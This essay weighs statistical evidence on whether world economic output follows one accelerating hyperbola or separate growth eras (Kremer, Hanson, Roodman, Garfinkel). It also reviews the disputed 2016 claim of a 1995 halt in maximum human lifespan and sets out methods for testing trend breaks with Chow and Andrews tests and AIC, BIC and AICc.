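The regional comparison tests whether more people lead to more invention, which the world population curve can't do. If technology had sped up for reasons unrelated to the number of people, world population could have followed the same hyperbola, but we wouldn't expect larger isolated regions to be ahead. The comparison also needs much less accurate data. The population of the Americas in 1500 is very uncertain, but even 100 million people would mean only 2.6 per square kilometre, well below the Old World.

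The comparison's main weakness is that it covers only five regions, which differed in more than size. Birchenall notes that Eurasia had more plants and animals suitable for farming, so geography might explain its lead. Birchenall proposes a fairer comparison between the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa, which both run north to south and had few animals suitable for domestication. Africa had more people, but in the year 800 the Americas had ten cities with over 20,000 people and sub-Saharan Africa had five. This is only moderate evidence against Kremer's model, because cities are a narrow measure of technology and the Sahara did not isolate Africa as completely as an ocean would have.

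Garfinkel objects that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain when China had around thirty times as many people. The model makes no prediction about this case, because ideas could travel between the two countries. But the population gap does mean that population size can't explain why industrialisation started in Britain rather than China.

Kremer also tried to predict the actual densities, with less success. When he chose g/(1−α) to match the Old World, the model gave 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate in the table. That value of g/(1−α) was more than six times the one from the world regression, and it implied that the Old World's population would have become infinite around 1573. Kremer notes that different starting assumptions raise the figure for the Americas to about 0.2, but a prediction this close to a singularity is too sensitive to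 its inputs to be a good test of the model.

The ranking of regions supports a link between population and invention, but it can't show that growth was hyperbolic. If doubling the population raised the rate of invention by only 26% (ψ = 1/3), each invention added a fixed amount to technology, and land's share was one third, the power of N in Kremer's general formula would be zero. Each region's population would then grow exponentially. Larger regions would still grow at a higher constant rate, and the ranking in 1500 would be the same.

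## World economic output: one accelerating curve or a few separate eras

World output is the number of people multiplied by their average income. Until about 1800, most people lived close to subsistence, so output grew at roughly the same rate as population. Estimates of output for that period are therefore subject to the uncertainty in the population figures. In the twentieth century, population growth slowed, but rising incomes kept output growing quickly. Output is therefore more likely than population to still follow a hyperbolic curve.

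Researchers have described world economic output over time either as a single accelerating curve with random ups and downs or as a few eras of steady growth with breaks between them.

### Hanson's growth modes

The best-known model of separate eras comes from the economist Robin Hanson's paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998; figures here are from the May 2000 revision). It treats world output since two million BC as several simultaneous processes, each growing at a constant exponential rate. A faster process starts out too small to notice, and when it outgrows the rest, total growth rises to a new rate and stays there.

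Simply adding the processes together took four of them, including one with a 58-year doubling time that matched no obvious era. Hanson therefore combined an old mode x and a new mode y with a more flexible formula:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is ordinary addition. A larger a makes the switch more abrupt, and an a near zero makes it very gradual. Three modes were then enough:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest | a for the transition |
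|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

Hanson explains the two values of a by saying that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other. In this version, the industrial transition is so gradual that it was only about half complete in 2020. That is why the world economy was doubling about every 15 years in 2000, rather than every six.

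The three-mode model had an average error of 1.7%, the four-term sum 1.8%, and the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004, 10%. The sum has eight constants and a simple hyperbola at most three, but the extra constants don't explain the difference in error. If the errors at Hanson's 54 data points were independent, the closer fit would improve AIC by more than 180 points, while the penalty for the extra constants would be about ten. But Hanson notes that the main errors are swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Errors at neighbouring points therefore tend to be in the same direction, and the 54 points carry much less information than independent ones would. An error below 2% is also far smaller than the uncertainty in the early data.

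Hanson then calculated that if a fourth mode sped up growth by as much as earlier ones had, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This narrow range comes from only three ratios, one of which compares early human growth with the evolution of animal brain size. The four-term sum gives anything from 18 days to four years.

The date is even less certain. If each mode multiplies output by a similar factor before the next arrives, the new mode should have appeared in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting gives 2067 or 2075.

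Hanson tested the models as forecasts by fitting them to data up to 1900. The four-term sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode version, which Hanson preferred, predicted 22-fold.

### Roodman's random hyperbola

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted one accelerating curve to 36 estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He did this work at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know whether economic history made an AI-driven explosion in growth more plausible.

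Roodman's model treats growth as random because shocks have lasting effects. A plague shrinks the economy, and a smaller economy grows more slowly, so one bad century can delay later growth. Ordinary curve fitting treats each deviation from the curve as independent of the others. Roodman also needed a method that could handle unevenly spaced data, since the first two observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart. He also hoped that randomness would make infinite output a possibility rather than a certainty.

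The equation appears in a technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). With Y for output and slightly simplified symbols, it is

dY = (sY^(1+B) + mY)dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term produces the hyperbolic growth, and B is the exponent that earlier sections called δ. The second term is steady growth or decay at a constant rate m. The last term adds a random shock at every instant, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman chose this form for the shocks because the substitution X = Y^(−B) turns the equation into one that financial economists had already solved. Roodman used the solution to calculate the probability of each observation given the one before it, then picked the constants that make the whole series most probable.

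The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46%, and the next doubling takes about two thirds as long. Starting from output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years. Even with randomness included, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability assumes the equation is exactly right, so it does not measure the chance that the equation is wrong.

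The same model produces very different histories when run forward from 10,000 BCE. In a sample of 20 runs, output exploded by 3000 BCE in one and had still not exploded by 5000 CE in others. Chance affects the results so much that the actual date of industrialisation is hardly a test of the model.

A better test is to fit the model only to the data before each observation and see where the next one falls among the simulated paths. If the model is right, the results should scatter evenly between the 0th and 100th percentiles. Two periods break the pattern:

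- Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 came in above the 90th percentile each time. The chance of this for any three given observations is one in a thousand.
- All four observations since 1990 were low, because growth was slower and steadier than the earlier record implied.

Roodman concludes from the first group that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. This is a significant concession, because he built the model partly to test whether the Industrial Revolution could be explained as random variation.

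### Garfinkel's case for one break

Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* compares the long acceleration with another possibility, that growth was slow for thousands of years and then moved to a faster rate over the few centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Before then, total output grew mostly because population did, so Garfinkel's main evidence is the population data from the previous section. From 5000 BC until a couple of centuries before industrialisation, an exponential curve fits those data better than a hyperbola with B = 1. If the fit starts in 10,000 BC, both curves fit about equally badly.

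Garfinkel thinks these data are too poor to decide anything, and leans towards a single break for other reasons. One is that coal removed a limit on energy. Before fossil fuels, nearly all useful energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water helped, but nobody could store their power or send it elsewhere. Another reason is that the sources of growth changed. In China between 200 and 1800, a large part of growth seems to have come from new crops and reclaimed land, and a smaller part from better machines.

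Economic historians also have detailed accounts of how such a change could start. In Robert Allen's account, as Garfinkel summarises it, expanding trade raised English wages while coal stayed unusually cheap. Machines that burned coal to save labour therefore became profitable in England first, and the industry that grew up around them supported more invention.

Barriers can matter more than size, as North and South Korea show. South Korea's growth rate may have been about ten times North Korea's for much of its history, and the main difference between them was their institutions. Every country may have faced some barriers before 1700. These arguments make a break believable, but they don't show that growth was flat beforehand. Garfinkel claims only that the two accounts are about equally plausible.

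### Replies from the other side

Paul Christiano replied that a long list of changes makes a sudden break less likely. If energy, finance, education and law all affect growth, and each changes on its own schedule, overall growth should speed up gradually. Garfinkel answered that the changes could have caused one another, and that historians generally think they did happen within the same few centuries.

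Christiano also objected that a series of three exponentials fits the post-1500 data terribly. Garfinkel didn't expect a clean curve during a transition, especially one that coincided with the arrival of American crops such as maize and potatoes, which raised populations in Europe and China. Defenders of one curve can explain away the Industrial Revolution as noise, and defenders of a break can explain away the centuries around it as a messy transition.

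Garfinkel and Christiano disagree most about how to weight the evidence. Garfinkel's basic regression gives each interval between estimates the same weight. Christiano expects growth to speed up after some number of doublings, however long those take, so a slow millennium with less than one doubling provides little evidence. On Roodman's figures, output doubled fewer than nine times in the nearly 12,000 years to 1820 and almost seven times in the two centuries since. Counting by doublings is reasonable if a larger economy grows faster, which is the point in dispute.

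Roodman's main defence is theoretical. Standard growth models produce steady growth because they assume that technology improves at a fixed rate. If people can invest in technology as they invest in factories, growth speeds up. Suppose labour, capital, skills and technology each start at 1 and produce 1 unit of output. If all four double, output rises to 4, because twice the inputs are used twice as well. Reinvesting at the same rate then adds 4 to each, raising it from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. Roodman knows of no comparably simple theory that produces growth in separate episodes.

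This supports acceleration but not necessarily a singularity. Roodman points out that population and technology also feed each other in an earlier model by the demographer Ronald Lee, on which Kremer built. Its solutions are exponentials of exponentials, which grow ever faster but never become infinite.

The theory also has to explain why income per person in the richest countries has grown so steadily. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that Kremer's loop, in which output raised population and population raised invention, broke when richer families began having fewer children. Davidson's earlier post, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, adds that new ideas probably get harder to find, so without the loop there is no reason to expect growth to have risen since 1880. On this view, Roodman's curve could describe the past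 correctly even if its projection for 2047 is wrong. This is the most convincing of the replies because it explains the recent slow growth that Roodman's model gets wrong.

### Why ten thousand years of data don't settle it

The record is long but contains little independent information. World output doubled fewer than sixteen times between 10,000 BCE and 2019, and there has been only one Industrial Revolution. Annual figures since 1950 add little, because neighbouring years resemble each other. When Roodman added them to a longer series starting in 1,000,000 BCE, the median explosion date moved from 2041 to 2060 and the fit failed its statistical checks.

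Much of the early data is also calculated from assumptions. Roodman multiplied McEvedy and Jones's population figures by income per person, which he assumed was $400 a year in 10,000 BCE. He filled the gaps between income estimates before 1500 by assuming that income rose with population. This assumption makes average income fall between 1300 and 1400, although historians think it rose in Europe after the Black Death. Hanson used a series by the economist Brad De Long, who inferred early incomes from population growth, using a relationship observed from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War. De Long also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four to account for better and more varied goods. That adjustment makes the industrial break look larger, and Roodman notes that goods had been improving before 1800 too.

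Roodman tested how errors in the early figures would affect the result by raising or lowering them all together, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest. The explosion date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This is a mild test, because errors that differ from one date to the next would do more to create or hide a bend in the curve.

Estimates of the singularity date for world output vary widely. Nielsen, in *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017), finds a single hyperbola with no industrial take-off, and says growth left it around 1955, 17 years before the singularity, which would have been in about 1972. Hanson's hyperbola gave 2004. Roodman's model gives 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019, so adding 19 years of data made the predicted date 16 years later.

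The years after 2000 provide a small test of Hanson's models and one of Roodman's fits, which used data only up to 2000. The table extends each past that year using its own constants, leaving out Roodman's random shocks.

| Model | Growth in world output, 2000 to 2019 |
|---|---|
| Hanson, four-term sum | 2.4-fold |
| Hanson, three modes | 2.7-fold |
| Roodman, without shocks | 4.9-fold |
| Actual, on Roodman's figures | 2-fold |

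All three predictions are too high. The four-term sum comes closest, and if De Long's adjustment for better goods continued after 2000, the actual figure would rise to about 2.3 and the sum would be nearly right. The result favours separate eras over one curve, but the test covers only two decades, and a model of constant growth since 1950 would probably have done well too.

Recent work on productivity also tends to support trend breaks. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong evidence that it rises by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, so its percentage growth rate slowly falls. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, had found that the yearly amount rose around 1650, 1830 and 1930. This pattern does not easily fit continuous acceleration,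 though output also grows when there are more workers and machines.

The accounts agree more about the distant future than about the past. Garfinkel thinks that even if past growth came in separate jumps, we should put the chance of another above 50%. Roodman adds that if each of Hanson's growth modes is followed by one a hundred times faster, the sequence also reaches a singularity. The accounts differ more about the near term. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* notes that a history of separate modes implies slower growth for now than a continuous curve does, possibly followed by a jump to much faster growth.

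On a smooth curve with Roodman's constants and a singularity in 2047, the world economy would grow about 6.5% a year in 2019 and 9% in 2026, far above the real rates. Under Hanson's model, there would be almost no warning of a new growth mode. In an example where the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, it raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, say from 4% to 4.24%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

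## The claimed 1995 halt in maximum human lifespan

A claimed breakpoint can also mark the end of growth. Dong, Milholland and Vijg reported in *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan* (*Nature*, 2016) that the age of the world's oldest people rose until the early 1990s and then stopped rising, at about 115. The paper made news around the world, and critics began publishing reanalyses within days. Much of the argument was about how to treat one woman, Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at age 122.

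### Two lines through 33 deaths

The researchers, geneticists in New York, used the International Database on Longevity, which holds checked records of supercentenarians, people who reached 110. They took 534 people who died in France, Japan, Britain and the United States between 1968 and 2006, and kept only the highest age at death in each year. This yearly maximum seemed to level off around 1995, so they split the series there and fitted a straight line to each part. They then did the same with a worldwide list kept by the Gerontology Research Group.

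| Source | Slope to 1994, years of age per year | Slope from 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| International Database on Longevity, 1968–2006 | +0.15 (p = .0007) | −0.28 (p = .27) |
| Gerontology Research Group, 1972–2015 | +0.12 (p = .0002) | −0.14 (p = .70) |

The p-value is the chance of getting a slope at least this far from zero if there were no real trend. Neither decline is statistically significant, and "Evidence for a limit to human lifespan" describes the later period as a plateau averaging 114.9 years. The paper puts the chance that the oldest person to die in a given year would be over 125 at less than 1 in 10,000, and concludes that maximum lifespan is probably "fixed and subject to natural constraints".

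They also found that the ages of the second- to fifth-oldest people to die each year followed the same pattern, and that the average age at death of supercentenarians had not risen since 1968. Improvements in survival were largest at around age 100 and shrank quickly after that. Newman and Easteal (2017), in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, trace this last result to rounding. The survival tables give whole numbers of survivors per 100,000 births, which are often zero at the highest ages, and the original analysis seems to have treated those zeros as ones. When Newman and Easteal recalculated survival from unrounded data, the drop in gains after age 100 disappeared.

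### What Jeanne Calment does to the slope

Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman, died in 1997 aged 122, and nobody else with verified records has lived as long. Brown, Albers and Ritchie (2017), in *Contesting the evidence for limited human lifespan*, showed how much the 1995 break depended on her.

Critics first objected to the choice of date. The original article justified 1995 only by noting that the plotted ages appeared to level off around then, so the same data both suggested the hypothesis and tested it. Vijg told the Dutch journalist van Santen that he had assumed the break in advance and that it was "something you can see with your own eyes" (*Nature article is wrong about 115 year limit on human lifespan*, 2016). Choosing the date this way makes the usual p-values too low, because a test will tend to find a difference in slopes at a date picked because the slopes looked different there.

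The series is also very short, with 534 people supplying 33 yearly maxima, 21 before the split and 12 after it. When Brown and colleagues replaced Calment's age with 114, the most common value in the series, the p-value for the difference between the two slopes rose from .02 to .09. Because the later line has only 12 points, changing that one age shrinks its decline from 0.28 to about 0.08 years of age per year.

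They then kept her age at death the same but moved her life seven years later, so that she died in 2004 instead of 1997. The line for 1995 to 2006 now sloped upward. Because 1997 and 2004 are equally far from the middle of that period, a very high point in 1997 tilts the line down by as much as the same point in 2004 tilts it up.

Moving Calment to 2004 weakens the case for a decline more than the case for a plateau. In the comments on the statistician Andrew Gelman's (2017) blog post, *No no no no no on "The oldest human lived to 122"*, one reader pointed out that even with this change, the later points show almost no trend. Brown replied that the imagined date shows only how sensitive the result is to small accidents, which seems right. But Brown and colleagues overstate their case when they write that without Calment there would be "no reason" to consider 1995 a change point, since p =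 .09 is still weak evidence for one. In these data, the decline clearly depends on a single data point, while the levelling-off is only uncertain.

### A straight line against a broken one

Dong and colleagues did not check whether one straight line would describe the whole period equally well. Berens and Wallis (2016) did so in *Unclear Evidence for a Limit to Human Lifespan*, nine days after the article appeared. On the 33 yearly maxima, the broken line scored better on AIC by 2.5 points, while the straight line scored better on BIC by 0.5. Both differences are small, and both calculations take the 1995 break date as given. Counting the date as one more fitted constant would cut the broken line's lead on AIC to 0.5 and raise the straight line's lead on BIC to about 4.

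Brown and colleagues made a similar comparison using the yearly average age at death of supercentenarians. A straight line fit these data about as well as the original paper's flexible curve by AIC, and better by BIC.

The Gerontology Research Group's list gives the break much more support. The version in the original article had no points between 1989 and 1996, the years around the supposed break. Two critics, Berens and Wallis, recovered a fuller list and found that the broken line scored better by 15 points on AIC and 11 on BIC, a lead large enough to remain after a penalty for choosing the break's date. This is the best statistical evidence for a change of pace in the 1990s.

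Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), however, consider the list unsuitable for statistical analysis in *Is there a cap on longevity?*, because it has no fixed plan for finding people and record-setters are more likely to get onto it. Newman and Easteal found a significant decline after 1995 in this list (p = .03), but not when they removed Calment (p = .9). They also found that the points in the original article matched people who had held the title of world's oldest person, not the oldest death in each year. If so, the points depend on one another, because nobody can take that title until the previous holder dies, as the University of Groningen's *Criticism of research on upper limit to human lifespan* (2017) notes.

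### The authors' reply

Vijg had said from the start that the result did not depend on Calment or on the exact year of the split. He and his coauthors supported this in a 2017 reply to the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who had published a revised "best-guess" version of the Gerontology Research Group's yearly maxima. This time they used segmented regression, which finds the split date that best fits the data.

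The broken-line fit put the break at 1997, with a slope of 0.16 before it and −0.04 after. De Grey had questioned the points for 1997, 1977 and 1999, so the fit was repeated as they were removed one after another. Removing 1997, Calment's year, moved the break to 1998, with a slope of 0.126 before it and almost zero after. The break stayed at 1998 when 1977 was also removed, and moved to 1995 without all three. The later segment was always close to 115 years. In every version, the broken line had a better AIC than a straight line or a smooth exponential curve.

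The new analysis answers the objection about Calment well. In the revised data, the change of slope remains without her, so it doesn't depend on a single point, although the decline in the original data did. The analysis also partly answers the objection about the date, because the authors used a search instead of choosing it by eye. But such a search also finds a break in a smooth curve, and the standard error on the first date was almost five years. The authors also tested only three removals, chosen because a critic had mentioned those years, rather than running a full leave-one-out test.

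The paper counts nine analyses that found no continued increase, but all nine used versions of the same list, so they are not independent confirmations. Its analysis of de Grey's figures, still split at 1995, found a positive slope of 0.052 for the later period, or about half a year per decade. The paper calls this indistinguishable from a plateau because it was not statistically significant, but the result is also consistent with a slow rise.

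The reply does not address the larger problem that the number of people who might have set each yearly maximum kept changing.

### Why yearly maxima are fragile

Each point in a series of yearly maximum ages at death is one person's age, however many others died that year. The expected maximum rises with the number of people included. The oldest of 40 supercentenarians will probably live longer than the oldest of five, even if they all face the same risks.

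Rootzén and Zholud (2017), in *Human life is unlimited*, provide a model that shows the size of the effect. They estimate that after age 110 the chance of surviving another year stays constant at about 47%, and that the average remaining life is 1.34 years. If n people die in a year, the expected age of the oldest is then

110 + 1.34 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

| Supercentenarian deaths in the year | Expected age of the oldest |
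|---|---|
| 1 | 111.3 |
| 5 | 113.1 |
| 10 | 113.9 |
| 20 | 114.8 |
| 40 | 115.7 |

This model has no upper limit on age, yet with about 20 deaths a year it produces an average maximum age almost equal to the plateau of 114.9 years. Once the number of deaths is large, each doubling adds about 0.9 years to the average maximum.

The number of deaths in the original data varied from 0 to 42 a year, partly because the countries' records cover different periods. England and Wales run from 1968 to 2006, the United States from 1980 to 2003, France from 1987 to 2003 and Japan from 1996 to 2005. The pool of data therefore grew while the maximum age at death was rising and shrank near the end, when the maximum was supposedly falling. According to Newman and Easteal, France and the United States had 62% of the verified supercentenarians alive in 2007, but the data include neither country after 2003.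 Medical News Today reported that Adam Lenart and James Vaupel also warned against combining the countries in this way.

Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018) reply in *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit* that the number of deaths jumped from 5 to 35 in the early 1990s, while the expected maximum rose only from about 113 to 115. They see a contradiction, but a maximum rises slowly as the number of deaths grows. Under the formula, a sevenfold increase adds about two and a half years.

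They also looked at each country separately. The slope fell from 0.7 to 0.2 in England and Wales and from 0.2 to −0.3 in France. In the United States the rise continued, and Japan had no data before 1995. This is weak evidence for a general halt. The French series has only nine years after the split, including the year Calment died, and the maximum in England and Wales was still rising.

Random variation would be a problem even with a constant pool. In Rootzén and Zholud's model, with 20 deaths every year, the yearly maximum is typically about 1.7 years above or below its average. The slope of a line through twelve such points has a standard error of about 0.14 years of age per year, nearly as large as the earlier rise of 0.15. Twelve yearly maxima therefore can't reliably distinguish a halt from a rise that continued at the old pace. Frontier series of AI scores can be similarly fragile,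 since each record depends on a single model.

### The dispute over a limit

Even a real break in the yearly maximum age would not establish a limit to human lifespan. Belzile and colleagues conclude that we can learn little or nothing about such a limit from trend lines through yearly maxima. The better method is extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for rare events such as record floods. It uses the ages of everyone above a high threshold.

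Despite their papers' opposing titles, the two sides agree on some of the evidence. Rootzén and Zholud found no sign that survival after 110 had improved over time, which fits the original finding that the average age of supercentenarians at death had stopped rising. Milholland and colleagues count this result as support for a limit. But more people now reach 110, and if that continues, the record should tend to rise slowly even if survival beyond that age does not improve.

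Milholland and colleagues now distinguish a strict limit, an age that nobody can pass, from an "effective limit", an age that people are extremely unlikely to pass. They claim only an effective limit, at about 125, and point out that under the constant-risk model a 110-year-old has less than a one in a trillion chance of reaching 150. The definition is reasonable, but an effective limit is weaker than the original article's "fixed" maximum and depends on how many people reach old age. Rootzén and Zholud's estimates imply that the chance of someone in western Europe, North America or Japan passing 125 between 2018 and 2042 is about 4% if the number of supercentenarian deaths grows linearly, and about 23% if it grows exponentially. The original article's figure of less than 1 in 10,000 a year implies less than 0.25% over the same period. Gelman objected that nothing in the original article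 justified such an extreme number.

Milholland and colleagues also cite three studies that used extreme value theory and found a finite limit. Belzile and colleagues attribute two of these results to the choice of data. In the Belgian study, most deaths were at 105 or younger, where the risk of death is still rising, and extrapolating that rise produces a limit. The Dutch study grouped people by year of death at a time when growing numbers of people were reaching old age, which biased it towards younger deaths. In Belzile and colleagues' own analysis, the risk levels off at around 109 and any limit is probably above 130. Other researchers doubt that the risk levels off and question the records behind that finding.

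A fixed limit near 115 has little support, but a limit well above Calment's age remains possible. *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts*, from 2023, still leaves the question open. Kane Tanaka of Japan died in 2022 at 119 and Lucile Randon of France in 2023 at 118, both above the range of 113.1 to 116.7 that Dong and colleagues gave for their plateau. Two unusually long lives can't establish a new trend any more than Calment's could, but they fit Rootzén and Zholud's forecast that the oldest age at death between 2018 and 2042 would fall between 119 and 128.

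Calment's record still stands in 2026. The oldest verified people alive in 2025 were born in 1908 or later, so none of them could break it before 2030. The record's long survival is only weak evidence for a limit on lifespan. Medford and Vaupel (*Human lifespan records are not remarkable but their durations are*, 2019) found that a record like Calment's was not surprising and gave it about a one in five chance of lasting until 2050.

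## How to test a hyperbola against a single break

In the lifespan dispute, critics raised the choice of date, the choice of data and the lack of a competing curve only after publication. An analyst can settle most of these before seeing any results. The following seven steps are for a series that might contain one break or follow a hyperbola.

1. Choose the series, the scale and the measure of error before fitting anything, and use the same ones for every curve. Otherwise a difference in method can look like a difference between curves. On an ordinary scale, a 10% miss at a value of 100 adds 10,000 times as much squared error as a 10% miss at a value of 1. On a logarithmic scale the two count equally.
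2. Fit a straight line, a line with one break, a smooth upward curve such as a quadratic, and a hyperbola. The straight line tests whether there is any acceleration to explain. The quadratic is a check on the hyperbola, which may beat the straight line only because it bends.
3. If the data suggested the date of the break, use a stricter test than for a date known in advance. A search over many dates has many chances to find a break by luck.
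4. Compare the curves by AIC and BIC, with a correction for small samples. Extra constants always bring a curve closer to the data, even when they describe only noise.
5. Refit every curve leaving out each point in turn, then again after moving uncertain dates within their plausible range. This exposes single-point breakpoints.
6. Fit the curves to early data, score their forecasts of later data, add an observation and repeat. A flexible curve can follow known data closely and still forecast badly.
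7. Write down what each curve predicts for the next few observations before they arrive. In step 6 the analyst has usually seen all the data already and may have picked the curves to suit them, as von Foerster and colleagues did before they credited Charlemagne with a forecast.

With y for the logarithm of the quantity, the four curves are:

| Curve | Formula for y | Constants |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | 2 |
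| One break | a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ) | 4 |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | 3 |
| Hyperbola | a − (1/δ) ln(T − t) | 3 |

In the second formula, the slope is b before the date τ and b + c after it, and the two lines meet at τ. The fourth formula is the logarithm of the general hyperbola from the first section. It has one fewer constant than the broken line, so it has a small advantage in step 4. If growth might be slowing, an S-curve also belongs on the list, as Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* for the length of tasks AI can complete.

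### Nine points on a line and one above it

Suppose a series has ten evenly spaced observations. The first nine are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, and the tenth is 12 instead of 10.

A line with a break at the ninth point passes through all ten. Its slope is 1 before the break and 3 after it, so the slope ratio is 3. But only the ninth and tenth points determine the later slope. If the tenth value were 11, the ratio would be 2, and if it were 19, the ratio would be 10. The line would fit perfectly each time, so the perfect fit is not evidence for any of these slopes.

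The data don't determine the date of the break either. A break at time 9.5 also fits perfectly, with a later slope of 5, and so does a break at 9.9, with a later slope of 21. An analyst could report any ratio from 3 upwards from the same observations.

Step 5 reveals the problem, because the break disappears without the tenth point. Changing that point's date has nearly as large an effect. If the value of 12 belongs to time 11, the later slope can be as low as 1.5, and if it belongs to time 12, the point lies on the old line. The supposed decline in maximum lifespan depended in a similar way on one data point, Jeanne Calment's death.

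Real measurements also scatter. Suppose the first nine values are 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5, 5, 6.5, 6.5, 8.5 and 8.5, and the tenth is still 12. The best line through the first nine is the same as before, but eight of them now miss it by half a unit. A search over all possible dates still puts the break at or just after the ninth point.

### The price of searching for a date

The Chow test, which dates from 1960, is for a break whose date the analyst knew beforehand. It compares the sum of squared errors with and without the break:

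F = (fall in squared error) / (remaining squared error / (n − 3))

This version assumes that the slope changes at a date known in advance. Here n is the number of observations, and the three constants are a level and two slopes. In the scattered series, a break at the ninth point cuts the squared error from 4.62 to 2.00, so F = 2.62/(2.00/7), or about 9.2, well above the 5% threshold of 5.6. However, nobody would have proposed the ninth point without first seeing the tenth, so the date was not known in advance.

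Donald Andrews's test for a break at an unknown date calculates F at every candidate date and keeps the largest value. The largest of many values tends to be high even when nothing has changed, so the test needs a higher threshold than a test at a single date. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives corrected thresholds for large samples. When one constant may change, the 5% threshold is 3.8 for a single date and 8.68 for a search over the middle 70% of the data. When two may change, such as level and slope, the thresholds are 6.0 and 11.7. In the one-constant case, if nothing had changed, F would reach 8.68 at a date fixed beforehand only 1 time in 300.

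The search skips the ends because a slope estimated from a few points is unreliable. Stata's manual page for *estat sbsingle* cites Andrews's advice to skip 15% at each end when there is no better guide. In the ten-point series, this makes the eighth point the last allowed date. F is higher there than at any other allowed date, but it is only 2.1, so the claimed break fails the test. But the econometrician Bruce Hansen warns in *Structural Breaks* (2012) that these tests have little power to detect breaks near the end of a series, the critical period for forecasting.

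Andrews's thresholds also assume that the explanatory variables have stable averages, but time keeps increasing, so it is safer to use simulations when testing for a break in a trend. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) did this for global temperatures from 1970 to 2023 in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*. They generated 100,000 artificial series with a steady trend and realistic noise, searched each one for its best break, and recorded the t-statistic, which is the change in slope divided by its standard error. It was below 3.11 in 95% of the series, so they used 3.11 as the threshold. For a date chosen in advance, the threshold would have been 2.01. The best candidate in the real data was 2012, when the slope rose by 53%, but its t-statistic was only 1.53, below both thresholds.

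Simulation matters most for small samples. Hansen tested for a break in a forecasting equation for US economic growth, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The large-sample formula gave p = .008, but a simulation suited to the sample gave p = .106, which is not significant.

### Scoring the four curves

With normally distributed errors, and leaving out terms that are the same for every curve, the scores in step 4 are

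AIC = n ln(SSE/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(SSE/n) + k ln n

where SSE is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of constants plus one for the size of the noise. BIC charges more than AIC for each constant once there are eight or more observations. The small-sample version of AIC, called AICc, adds another charge:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

The extra charge is small when n is much larger than k, and grows rapidly as k approaches n. The scattered ten-point series gives these results:

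| Curve | SSE | AIC | BIC | AICc | Prediction for the 11th point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4.62 | −1.7 | −0.8 | 2.3 | 11.8 |
| Quadratic | 4.25 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 7.4 | 12.4 |
| Hyperbola | 4.09 | −1.0 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 12.9 |
| One break | 2.00 | −6.1 | −4.6 | 8.9 | 15 or more |

AIC and BIC both favour the break, by about four points over the straight line. AICc ranks it last because, with ten observations, the correction adds 15 points to the broken line's score and only 4 to the straight line's. With thirty observations, the corrections would be 2.5 and 0.9, and the choice between AIC and AICc would seldom matter. With ten or fifteen AI records, that choice can decide the result.

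The correction also limits the number of breaks. Each extra break adds two constants, and with ten observations the penalty becomes infinite at three breaks. *Hybrid Smoothing for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2024) uses a variant of AICc with a similar upper limit.

The best-fitting hyperbola has its singularity near time 20, ten steps after the last observation, but it hardly fits better than the straight line. A hyperbola can't rise sharply at the last point without also bending through the earlier ones, whereas a line with a break can. One unusually high final score will therefore tend to favour a break, whatever the underlying process.

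The segments of the broken line in these calculations meet. If an analyst also allows a jump between them, the penalty for the break date should be larger. Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025), in *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models*, show that the AIC penalty for the date should be 2 when the segments meet, as for any other constant, but 6 when they don't. The 1995 break in the lifespan data allowed a jump, and it led by 2.5 points on AIC with no penalty for the date. With the penalty of 6, it trails by 3.5.

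No penalty is right for every case. Using AIC can lead to a model with too many constants, no matter how much data there is. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) suggests this is one reason researchers use AIC less than BIC for finding breaks. A lead of one or two points on any of these scores is only weak evidence that one model is better.

### Errors that resemble their neighbours

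All these calculations assume that each error is independent of the one before. If errors persist, a single chance error can produce a run of high values, and a test that counts each value as separate evidence will overstate the strength of the evidence.

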